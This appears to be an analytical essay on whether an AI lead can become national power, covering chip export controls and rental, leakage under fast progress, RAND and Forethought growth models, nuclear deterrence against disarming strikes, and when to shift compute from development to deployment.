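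Renting may be the larger channel. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This was legal because US export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, put China's rented foreign capacity at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By comparison, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips at roughly $50,000 each, servers included. The seven-to-one ratio is based on where chips are located, so it leaves out a substantial part of what Chinese companies can use.

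The US government and American laboratories acted simultaneously against smuggling, foreign rental and distillation in November 2026, according to the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The new chip controls were still pending at the start of December, when Pensalwar (2026), in *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, urged Congress to go further. Enforcement also has to overcome strong commercial incentives. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) compares the Chinese market's attraction for Huang to that of Tolkien's One Ring.

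Parekh, a commentator, illustrates the likely effect with an American lead that grows from between three and six months to nine months. His estimate is lower than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks possible. Anthropic also cites a study in which tighter restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, and it expects a chip shortage to make distillation harder, since doing it well takes a certain amount of compute. These effects would take time to appear, because Chinese companies still have their existing chips, and the models they release in early 2027 will partly reflect research they did before the controls tightened.

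### Whether leaks speed up too

All these channels took their present form while AI research moved at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo argues that they would still operate at that speed even if the leader's research accelerated. If a country began to make progress 100 times as fast, foreign engineers would still need about as long to buy its new product, take it apart, work out how it was made and set up their own production. By the time they finished, the leader would have developed several newer versions.

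Suppose that every discovery the leader makes reaches the follower after 12 months, and that the follower has no other source of progress. Effective compute triples each year, as in the earlier examples. The follower then stays one year behind, and the leader's best system is 3 times as capable as the follower's.

Suppose the leader's progress becomes four times as fast while the delay stays at 12 months. For the first year, the follower is still receiving discoveries from before the acceleration, so the gap widens gradually. After six months, the leader has gained two years of ordinary progress and the follower half a year, so the total gap is 2.5 years and the leader's system is about 16 times as capable. After a full year, the gap reaches four years of ordinary progress, and the leader's system is 3^4 = 81 times as capable. The gap stays at four years for as long as the leader keeps up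 the pace.

The lag stays at 12 months throughout, so a measurement in days, like Raschka's, would show no change while the capability gap grew from 3-fold to 81-fold.

The opposing view is that copying would speed up as well. If AI can design something new four times as fast, it should be able to design a copy at least four times as fast, because a copier starts with clues such as a working product, a demonstration or a published paper. The outcome then depends on how much of the 12 months is spent on work that AI can speed up.

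| Leader's speed | What happens to copying | Delay | Leader's advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Unchanged | 12 months | 3-fold |
| Fourfold | Unchanged | 12 months | 81-fold |
| Fourfold | Half of the work becomes four times as fast | 7.5 months | 16-fold |
| Fourfold | All of the work becomes four times as fast | 3 months | 3-fold |

There is already some evidence that AI speeds up copying from clues. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked out attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser from published security fixes, for about $1,000 each. This kind of work had taken people considerable time and expertise. GLM-5.3 was also a follower's model, months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. But a program can quickly check whether an attack works, whereas a follower reproducing a new training method needs chips to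 run experiments, and one reproducing a lithography machine has to build it.

The half-and-half row is probably closer to the truth than either extreme, because AI can speed up reading papers, analysing products and rewriting software much more than it can speed up smuggling, recruiting staff or building factories.

The two sides also tend to assume different kinds of follower. Kokotajlo's argument is strongest when the leader has superhuman AI and its rivals still rely mostly on people. The reply assumes that the follower has AI almost as good as the leader's, perhaps because it can rent or copy a recent model, as in Whitfill's example. Which assumption is right depends largely on how fast the leader is moving. At the 1.9-fold pace that METR estimated for Anthropic's models, a fixed 12-month delay would give the leader about an 8-fold advantage, and a follower a few months behind would have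 quite similar tools. If progress accelerated 100-fold, Kokotajlo expects that a project six months behind would lack AI as good as the best human researchers. It would therefore copy faster than people could, but far more slowly than the leader invented.

Kokotajlo adds that some leaks would stop once AI does all the research, because few or no people would know the important secrets and a foreign government couldn't place a human spy in a workforce of AI systems. A leader with better AI could also defend its networks better. These effects would mostly stop theft and staff moves, but distillation would continue for as long as the leader sold access to a model worth copying.

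Even a leader making very fast progress would depend on other countries for a while. It would need ASML's chipmaking machines and TSMC's chip factories, and either company could hold out for a large share of the profits or wait six months and do business with the follower. Kokotajlo thinks a company with superhuman AI could get around such suppliers by buying them out or hiring their staff and subcontractors. If it couldn't, software progress might slow before the leader had turned its advantage into factories, robots or weapons, giving the follower time to catch up.

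## Whether a lead in AI becomes national power

A country with the best AI gains power only by turning it into a bigger economy, a stronger military or better decisions. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) look for AI's effects in much the same areas: deterrence and the use of force, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand its surroundings. Their OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, draws on interviews with senior national security leaders.

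The resources are the easiest part to model. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AI would widen by itself instead of fading. Sytsma uses the term decisive economic advantage (DEA) for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can't restore the balance. The name echoes Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but a country could have a DEA without the means to dominate anyone by force.

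### Three gaps and three equations

Sytsma's model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can do any job a person can. It tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap, x, compares how productive each bloc's technology makes a unit of labour. The deployment gap, z, compares how much labour each bloc has per person, counting AI workers as well as people. The hardware gap, h, compares the chips, data centres and power available to run that AI. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so parity is 0, a twofold lead is 0.69 and a hundredfold lead is 4.6. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold.

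The gaps change over time as follows:

dx/dt = φ + λx × x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h, if positive)

dh/dt = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's temporary head start, which lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades. (β and λ have different meanings here from those in the Jones model.)

In the top equation, the technology gap, x, tends to close as knowledge spreads (λx is negative), but the leader also learns from the AI it uses, at a rate β. It can't learn from AI it lacks the hardware to run, so only the smaller of the deployment gap, z, and the hardware gap, h, counts. In the middle equation, better technology encourages wider use (ρ), while imitation erodes the deployment gap (λz). If deployment gets ahead of hardware, the shortage pulls it back (τ). In the bottom equation, a richer bloc buys more hardware (μ), while its rival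 closes the gap by building its own (λh). If investment adjusts quickly, the income gap, y, equals x plus the part of the deployment gap that hardware can support. Slow investment delays the income gap, but when hardware is plentiful it doesn't change whether the gap widens.

A lead can grow without limit in three ways.

RSI enters the model through λx, the leader's self-improvement minus whatever leaks to the follower. If λx is positive, a technology gap widens by itself. Even a powerful self-improvement loop could have a negative λx if its results leaked fast enough. Sytsma counts any positive value as an intelligence explosion, which is a much weaker condition than growth without limit in finite time.

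In the deployment flywheel, using AI produces experience that improves the technology, which leads to more use. When hardware is plentiful, this loop outpaces diffusion if β × ρ is greater than λx × λz.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can reinvest its extra income in more hardware, which lets it run more AI, learn more and earn more. The lead then grows if β × μ is greater than λx × (λh + μ).

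The flywheel and the reinvestment loop don't require AI that improves itself, so a country could widen its lead over other countries even if its technology steadily leaked abroad.

### The "stable gap" case

Sytsma illustrates the model with several sets of values. In the "stable gap" case, each gap would shrink by roughly 15% a year if nothing added to it.

| Symbol | Meaning | "Stable gap" value | Range in the simulations |
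|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Technology gap's effect on itself | −0.15 | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Deployment gap's effect on itself | −0.15 | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Hardware gap's effect on itself | −0.15 | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning from use | 0.2 | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Effect of better technology on use | 0.4 | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Effect of income on hardware | 0.05 | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | Strength of the hardware bottleneck | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

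With plentiful hardware, this case would be unstable, because the flywheel's strength is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, well above the stability limit of 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. The logarithmic gaps would eventually double about every five years. At that rate, a twofold income lead would become fourfold in five years and about sixteenfold in ten.

But hardware runs short almost immediately, because the deployment gap grows while the hardware gap shrinks. The reinvestment loop's strength is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, below 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so the lead doesn't compound. Sytsma's appendix lists two further conditions for stability under scarce hardware and quick investment, and both hold: the bottleneck is stronger than any tendency of deployment to feed itself (0.4 > −0.15), and λx + λh + μ is negative (−0.25).

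"Stable" is still a slightly misleading name, because the gap does close with these values. But it takes about 32 years to halve, so it looks nearly permanent over the model's 20-year horizon.

In this example, a shortage of hardware protects the follower because the leader can't run as much AI as it would like. Chip controls could remove some of that protection. If they slowed the follower's catch-up in hardware from 15% to 10% a year, the right-hand side of the condition would fall to 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075. That is below 0.01, so the lead would grow. But it would take almost 60 years to double, and few governments would notice growth that slow, so knowing that a lead is growing is not much use without knowing how fast.

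### What the simulations can show

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The report counts the runs that reach a hundredfold income gap within 20 years as a way to pick out the extreme cases. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that gap. If the leader then spent 10% of its income on AI hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's annual output.

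| Head start | Investment | Gap eventually closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start makes extreme outcomes more common but hardly affects how often the gap closes. This reflects the model's linear equations more than anything about AI, since in such equations the size of the initial lead can't determine whether it grows or shrinks. The middle category is milder than it sounds, because the leader's income after 20 years is on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

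Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. The sampling explains much of this figure, so it is limited evidence that RSI is the likely route to dominance. The range for λx runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the draws are positive. Within the sampled ranges, any positive λx makes the lead grow, so these runs diverged by assumption.

In Sytsma's sample of 4,000 runs, 51% reached a hundredfold gap, but the share depended heavily on self-reinforcement (a positive λx). About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and 78% of those (1,942) reached the gap. Only about 5% of the other runs did (82 of roughly 1,500). Someone who gives self-reinforcement a 20% chance instead of 62% would put the overall share at about 20%. This estimate is rough because it leaves all the other parameter ranges unchanged.

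The top of the λx range is the least certain number in the model. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's figures, in which AI software improves by about 1.4 a year in logarithms, and assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast, adding 3 × 1.4 a year. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.53. The quarter is a guess about leaks, which are the point in dispute. The result is also an advantage in speed, whereas λx multiplies the existing gap, so the two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Setting λx to 0.5 understates the advantage Sytsma derived when the gap is smaller than this, and increasingly overstates it as the gap grows larger.

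A shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcing technology took only three years.

### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma also tested two responses that begin once the leader's income is five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's frontier research and restricts its access to hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

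| Response | Hundredfold gaps averted, with self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works much better without self-reinforcing technology because it can break the loop at several points. When technology is self-reinforcing, most denial measures act on later steps, such as deployment, while the technology gap keeps widening on its own. In the self-reinforcing cases where strong denial failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average.

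Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this better for self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevents about a quarter of the extreme outcomes if it starts early enough. In the other cases, strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points, and the strength of the denial makes a very large difference, as the table shows. The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs.

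The exercise doesn't explain how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would deny the leader anything. The follower would need to control something the leader can't easily replace. In practice, export controls are mostly used by the leader against the follower, and the simulations don't test whether they would work in that direction.

### When one side leads in technology and the other in use

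In the model, the same bloc always has the head start in all three areas. But the dispute between racing and diffusion is largely about a case where the United States has better AI models and China uses its own more widely.

For example, with the "stable gap" values and plentiful hardware, if the United States' technology were 1.7 times as good as China's, the United States would still pull away unless China had more than about 2.1 times as much labour per person, counting AI workers. Beyond that point, China's greater experience would eventually give it the better technology too. Such a large difference in labour is hard to reach today, when AI adds little to most countries' labour, but AI that can do any job could make it possible. Different values of β and ρ would move the threshold. The shorter *Decisive Economic Advantage* argues more generally that China's record of building infrastructure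 and deploying technology on a large scale gives it ways to gain an advantage without the best frontier models.

Other simplifications could make the lead look more durable than it would be. In the model, the two blocs don't trade goods, third countries play no part, and the coefficients stay fixed for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap might level off, though at a very large size. The model also assumes that AI remains under human control, so it leaves out the danger that people who want restraint fear most, which is losing that control.

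### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies economic growth theory to this question. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size stays the same. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can invest its output in more of them, which increases output further. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger, so the larger economy's relative lead grows. Most economists don't expect advanced AI to speed up growth that much.

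Davidson illustrates the idea with a formula in which output grows from its starting value Y0 to Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t) after t years. Suppose one economy starts at 2 and another at 1, and k is 0.025. The larger economy is 3 times as large as the smaller after 10 years, 5 times after 15 years, and 21 times after 19 years. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output after 20 years, so it can hold only for a while.

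Trade changes the argument because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output, which Davidson considers possible. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

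Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make everything it needs. America would have to work out for itself what ASML knows before it could produce more chips. But an economy that doubles every year might make up even a large loss in only a couple of years, so Davidson doesn't think dependence on suppliers would stop a determined leader.

The spread of technology through trade is a more serious obstacle to turning a lead in AI into national power. Suppose the United States has superhuman AI and Germany has factories, machines and workers. The most profitable arrangement is for American AI to tell German workers how to build robots in German factories. If several American AI companies compete for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. The robots would be in Germany, where they would help build the next generation. Most of the world's factories are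 outside the United States, so ordinary commerce would put most of the new technology there too.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. The American government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies, which would make the country poorer for a while and offend its allies. Such an effort would most likely come from a group of democracies that extended today's chip controls to keep authoritarian countries behind. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also attempt it.

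Sytsma's RAND model treats the rate of diffusion as fixed, whereas Davidson treats it as largely dependent on policy. A government could move λx from negative to positive by blocking exports, but the RAND model doesn't include the cost of doing so. The government would also have to give up most of the foreign sales that advocates of American leadership want to promote. Chip controls aimed at one rival are much cheaper than a general ban on exporting AI, which is probably why governments have gone no further than chip controls.

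A country could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the energy available in space, it would keep that share after its rivals caught up in technology. It is unclear whether a country could take a larger share of that energy than its share of world output, and other countries would have strong reasons to prevent it.

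### Against a nuclear-armed rival

The political scientist James Fearon argues that an AI lead would have much less military value than people expect. His example is North Korea, which the United States can't safely invade even though the American economy is already hundreds of times the size of North Korea's. Fearon's paper is one of five in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned.

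Before nuclear weapons, a country could defend itself only with enough soldiers, tanks and factories, or with a strong ally. Now a nuclear-armed country that has lost every battle can still destroy its enemy's cities. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The country that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is much weaker.

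To escape this, the leader would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons before it could use them, or build an almost perfect defence. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Even with only 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37%.

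The rival can also respond by adding decoys, moving weapons unpredictably and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If missile defence became very good, the rival could deliver bombs without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly out of concern about American missile defence. A country might also smuggle small bombs into its enemy's territory in advance. Such measures could preserve deterrence but, as Fearon acknowledges, they would be dangerous.

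A strike also has to destroy almost the whole arsenal to be worth attempting. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue in an interview with 80,000 Hours (summarised in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*) that if just 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal survived, it could do enormous damage to the United States. Five per cent of a 600-warhead arsenal is 30 warheads, so a president who believed that a strike would be 95% effective would still have to expect to lose several cities.

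Fearon acknowledges that he has no answer if AI could take control of the minds of a rival's leaders and generals. He thinks a debate that allows AI any power consistent with physics can't lead to sensible policy. That is reasonable, but it means he has shown only that the AI he can imagine wouldn't end nuclear deterrence, and superintelligence might do things nobody has imagined.

### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

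*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives a more concrete reason to doubt Fearon. In Pimpale's view, the obstacles to a disarming strike have always been matters of cost. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, defence is hopeless. But if AI cuts the cost of the leader's interceptors to $100,000 each while the follower's missiles still cost $1 million, the leader can afford to build more interceptors than the follower can build missiles.

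Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford the kind of sensors and interceptors that Aschenbrenner describes. Radar satellites would look for the wakes that submarines leave on the surface, laser satellites would search the upper 200 metres of the ocean, and underwater drones would follow any submarines detected. The radar satellites would also track mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to strike.

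Pimpale's own evidence doesn't easily support the tenfold saving. At two American rocket companies, research and development makes up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales 21% to 22%. If AI made all of that free, the 31% to 51% that goes on production would remain, so costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by two thirds or more. Pimpale thinks they could, because much of the price of components is also engineering and paperwork. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. However, anyone building tens of thousands of interceptors would already spread the engineering cost over all of them, so AI would save less on each one.

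The follower's costs would also fall once its AI improved. If the follower is nine months behind and the leader needs five years to build its satellites and interceptors, the follower will have equally good AI to plan its countermeasures for most of that time. The leader's cost advantage would last only if the follower fell much further behind, or if new models improved so much every few months that a nine-month lag was crippling.

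A very fast self-improvement loop could produce that situation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues, much as Aschenbrenner does, that a government using self-improving AI for weapons research might leap ahead before rivals could protect their ability to retaliate. Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, also lists a very fast takeoff among the things that could leave rivals vulnerable until they adapt. But the leader would still have to launch its satellites and interceptors where the rival could see them and respond.

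The disagreement between Fearon and Pimpale is mostly about timing. Fearon considers a rival that has time to adapt, while Pimpale considers one whose countermeasures cost too much or come too late. On present evidence, lags last months and construction takes years, so Fearon has the better case when the opponent is a country such as Russia or China. That would change if AI also made building things much faster.

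### Advantages short of disarmament

Nuclear weapons protect a country's survival much better than its distant interests. An AI lead could therefore be an important advantage in a conflict over territory that one side values less than its own existence, though it would fall well short of bringing world domination. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which better targeting helps disable American forces in the western Pacific. Drones had a comparable effect when Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh.

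Better AI wouldn't necessarily favour the attacker. Better surveillance and targeting may help the defender more, because advancing troops have to cross open ground. AI that is good at breaking into military networks could also make both sides less confident that their own systems would work, and so less willing to start a war. A country that could secure its own networks while shutting down its rival's would have a much greater advantage, at least briefly, but Fearon doesn't know whether this is realistic.

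Turning a new weapon design into a useful force takes factories, training and many decisions by people who disagree. Fearon suspects that AI's most important military effect may be to make some countries' arms industries far more efficient than others'. This would favor countries that adopt AI widely, as diffusion theory predicts.

### What leaders believe

A mistaken belief in an AI breakthrough could be dangerous even if the technology could never disarm anyone. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection that leaders act on what they expect AI to do. A government that thinks its rival is about to become invulnerable might attack the rival's laboratories, power stations or researchers, for much the same reasons that sabotage is a plausible deterrent. Miles Brundage, another contributor, worries that the strategic balance could appear to change within weeks, leaving no time for the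 dialogue and arms control that helped stabilise the Cold War.

Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress could be safer if governments can observe it, because she sees the long uncertainty before AGI, when neither side knows what the other has, as the most dangerous period. Advanced AI might then help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions. This depends on transparency, which racing would make less likely by encouraging secrecy. In 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

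Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. They also think a country with a temporary lead would be too unsure how large the lead is or how long it will last to do anything dramatic with it. But the same uncertainty could frighten the country that is behind into acting. Mueller advises a leading country not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival. He admits that Washington has little control over such claims, since American AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate that potential to investors.

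## When to develop and when to deploy

A state must decide how long to keep improving AI before deploying it, even if it doesn't know how long its lead will last. Chips used for experiments can't run AI for a ministry at the same time, so each month of development means a month without the benefits of deployment. The model below is illustrative and far too simple to set policy, but it shows what the decision depends on.

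### A simple model

Suppose a country has a fixed amount of compute and faces a contest that ends after T years. While the compute goes to development, capability grows at a continuous rate g. When the country switches to deployment, capability stops growing and produces value in proportion to its level. If capability starts at 1 and the country switches after s years, the total value is

e^(g × s) × (T − s)

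The country's total benefit from AI is how good the AI is when the country switches from development to deployment, multiplied by how long the country then uses it. Waiting one more day makes the AI slightly better for all the remaining days but loses a day of use. If development improves the AI at a constant proportional rate of g per year, waiting is worthwhile as long as g multiplied by the remaining years is more than 1. The best plan is therefore to put all the compute into development until 1/g years remain, then put all of it into deployment. If the whole contest is shorter than 1/g years, the country should deploy from the start.

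If capability triples every year, g is ln 3, or about 1.1, so deployment takes up the last 11 months. The table shows a three-year contest, with value measured in years of using today's AI.

| Years of development | Capability at the switch | Years of use | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 9.0 |
| 2.5 | 15.6 | 0.5 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 | 24.2 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

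The exact date matters little here, since switching two months early or late loses only about 2% of the best possible value. If a self-improvement loop makes growth four times as fast, the deployment phase shrinks to under three months. Switching two months early then reduces the value by 17%, switching two months late reduces it by 44%, and a country that switches three months late gets nothing. Fast self-improvement is therefore a reason to develop for longer, but a cautious government would also plan to switch somewhat before the best date.

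This analysis treats capability and usefulness as the same thing, but they are different. Suppose that tripling effective compute makes AI only 40% more useful. Then the relevant g is about 0.34, the deployment phase lasts three years, and the country in the table should start using its AI immediately. Much of the disagreement between supporters of racing and supporters of diffusion is about the value of g.

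The result also depends on the end date. A government might take it from a forecast of transformative AI, such as Anthropic's 2028, or from the year it fears a war. But if the date slips by a year every year, as Ding jokes it does, a country that follows the model will keep developing its AI forever and never use it.

### Time to absorb it

Deployment rarely brings benefits immediately. Suppose institutions need d years to absorb a new system, during which it produces nothing. The country then has to switch from development to deployment d + 1/g years before the end. If d is two years and capability triples annually, that is 2.9 years. If capability grows four times as fast, it is still 2.2 years, because faster growth shortens only the 1/g part.

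*National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021), a paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives some idea of why d can be long. A military that wants to use machine learning needs a steady supply of structured, labelled and cleaned data, often from sensors that store it in different formats. It also has to overcome resistance within its own ranks. The US Air Force preferred crewed bombers to intercontinental missiles until President Eisenhower pressured it directly. Many European militaries failed to copy Napoleon's mass armies even after his victories, because such armies threatened the existing hierarchy. Daniels and Chang add that medium-sized powers may sometimes adopt innovations faster than large ones.

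A country can avoid most of this delay by preparing while development continues. A hospital can organise its records and train its staff with this year's model, then replace the model when a better one arrives. If institutions finish preparing before the switch, d drops out of the calculation and the country can again wait until 1/g years remain.

This is probably the best argument for diffusion programmes in a country that expects fast self-improvement. Diffusion theory usually assumes that the technology improves slowly enough for adoption to decide the outcome. When improvement is fast, the early systems need not be worth much in themselves, because their main purpose is to prepare institutions for later ones. But this works only if the preparation carries over. An office that rebuilds its work around one model's weaknesses may have to do it again when the next model doesn't share them.

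### A contest that could end tomorrow

A war, a rival's breakthrough or a serious accident could end the contest before the planned date. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance of this happening in any short period is h times the length of the period. With no fixed end date, waiting raises capability at rate g but risks getting nothing at rate h, so development is worth continuing only while g is greater than h.

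If usefulness triples in a year, development stops being worthwhile when the contest has more than a two-thirds chance of ending within that year.

| Yearly growth in usefulness | Length of the deployment phase, without hazard | Yearly chance of an early end at which development stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 3 years | 29% |
| 3-fold | 11 months | 67% |
| 81-fold | under 3 months | 99% |

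If there is a chance of an end before the fixed date, the country should switch from development to deployment modestly earlier than it would with the fixed date alone. For example, if usefulness triples every year, a 40% yearly chance of an early end lengthens the deployment phase from 11 months to about 15.

The thresholds look very high because the model includes only what a country gains from using AI before the contest ends. Even an 11% yearly chance of human extinction, roughly the limit in Lifland and colleagues' example, would hardly affect the plan, since extinction counts as no worse than an early end to the contest. This is a serious flaw, because the model leaves out what extinction would destroy after the contest.

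The hazard may also depend on the country's own choices. If rivals threaten sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, a visible push towards self-improving AI makes an early end more likely. Development would then have to produce faster growth to be worthwhile.

### When use helps development

In the basic model, a country or company should never develop and deploy at the same time. Real companies do both, most obviously because deployment brings in money. Imagine two companies with 100 units of compute each. One uses all of it for research and can't afford any more. The other uses half to serve customers, and its earnings and investors let it triple its compute every year. After about eight months the second company has more research compute than the first, and after 14 months it has done more research in total.

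Anthropic would find it very hard to honour its contracts for future compute and infrastructure if it took its chips away from customers and put them all into research. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the company's October prospectus that it took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. The prospectus also listed $542 billion to $567 billion in commitments for future compute and infrastructure. That is about 12 years of revenue at the second quarter's pace, though the contracts run for as long as 20 years.

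A company can develop AI first and deploy it later, at least for a while, if investors believe the revenue will come. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans for $50 billion of infrastructure when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI identified nearly that much debt connected with the project, and lenders had arranged much of it before the company's revenue jumped in 2026. A government has more freedom because it can tax, but it would have to explain to voters why expensive AI was doing so little for them.

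Deploying a model may also produce data and lessons that improve the next one. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar presents this as part of OpenAI's strategy, arguing that better products bring in "more demand, usage, and learning", which help the company improve its models and hardware. The deployment flywheel in Sytsma's model works similarly. The size of the benefit is unclear, and a company that sells AI products has an incentive to say it is large.

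Cunningham and colleagues show that AI progress could in principle keep accelerating even without better algorithms, if more capable AI raises economic output and the extra money pays for more training compute. Leaving data aside, each extra point on the capability scale they use would have to raise output by about 15%. They found little direct evidence of how output responds to capability.

### When use helps rivals

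Releasing a model can also shrink its developer's lead. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and each public release helps the follower cut the gap to four months. If capability triples every year, the leader's advantage falls from 1.7-fold to 1.4-fold. If it grows 81-fold a year, the advantage falls from 9-fold to 4.3-fold. Losing two months of lead therefore matters much more when progress is fast, which gives the leader a stronger reason to withhold its best model.

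A model can also be deployed without a public release. A government can use it inside its own ministries, or a company can offer it to a few trusted customers. Restricting access makes distillation harder, but it gives up revenue and some of the wider economic benefit. The developer can still use the model for its own research, so a company that restricts a model may be shifting from deployment to development even if it assigns no more chips to research.

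### How companies divide their compute

The frontier companies split their resources close to evenly between development and deployment. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half for customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research took a larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a 60/40 split. The Anthropic figures are approximate because Epoch AI derived them from press reports of the company's near-final projections for the year.

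The compute used for research can grow even as its share of the total falls. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. If the research share had dropped from 70% to 50% over that year, research would still have ended it with more than three times as much compute as before. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

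On these figures, a crash programme could achieve only a limited gain. If Washington ordered OpenAI to stop serving customers and use all its compute for research, its research compute would at most double. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, that is about six months of growth. The order would also cut off the revenue that pays for this growth, so the company could be worse off within a year or two. Such an order makes sense only if the contest is short or the state pays for the chips.

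Moving compute between development and deployment may also become harder as chips become more specialised. OpenAI has developed Jalapeño, a chip designed for inference. Such chips could still run AI agents for OpenAI's own researchers, but probably not a large training run. A country that fills its data centres with them would have partly decided how to divide its compute years in advance. On the other hand, Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to several kinds of chip at different cloud providers, which should make it easier to shift capacity.

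Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion and still found that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Using a chip for research therefore means giving up sales. The median OpenAI researcher's use of AI reached $2,400 a day at list prices in October. At that rate, a working year's use would bring in about $600,000 if it were sold to customers instead.

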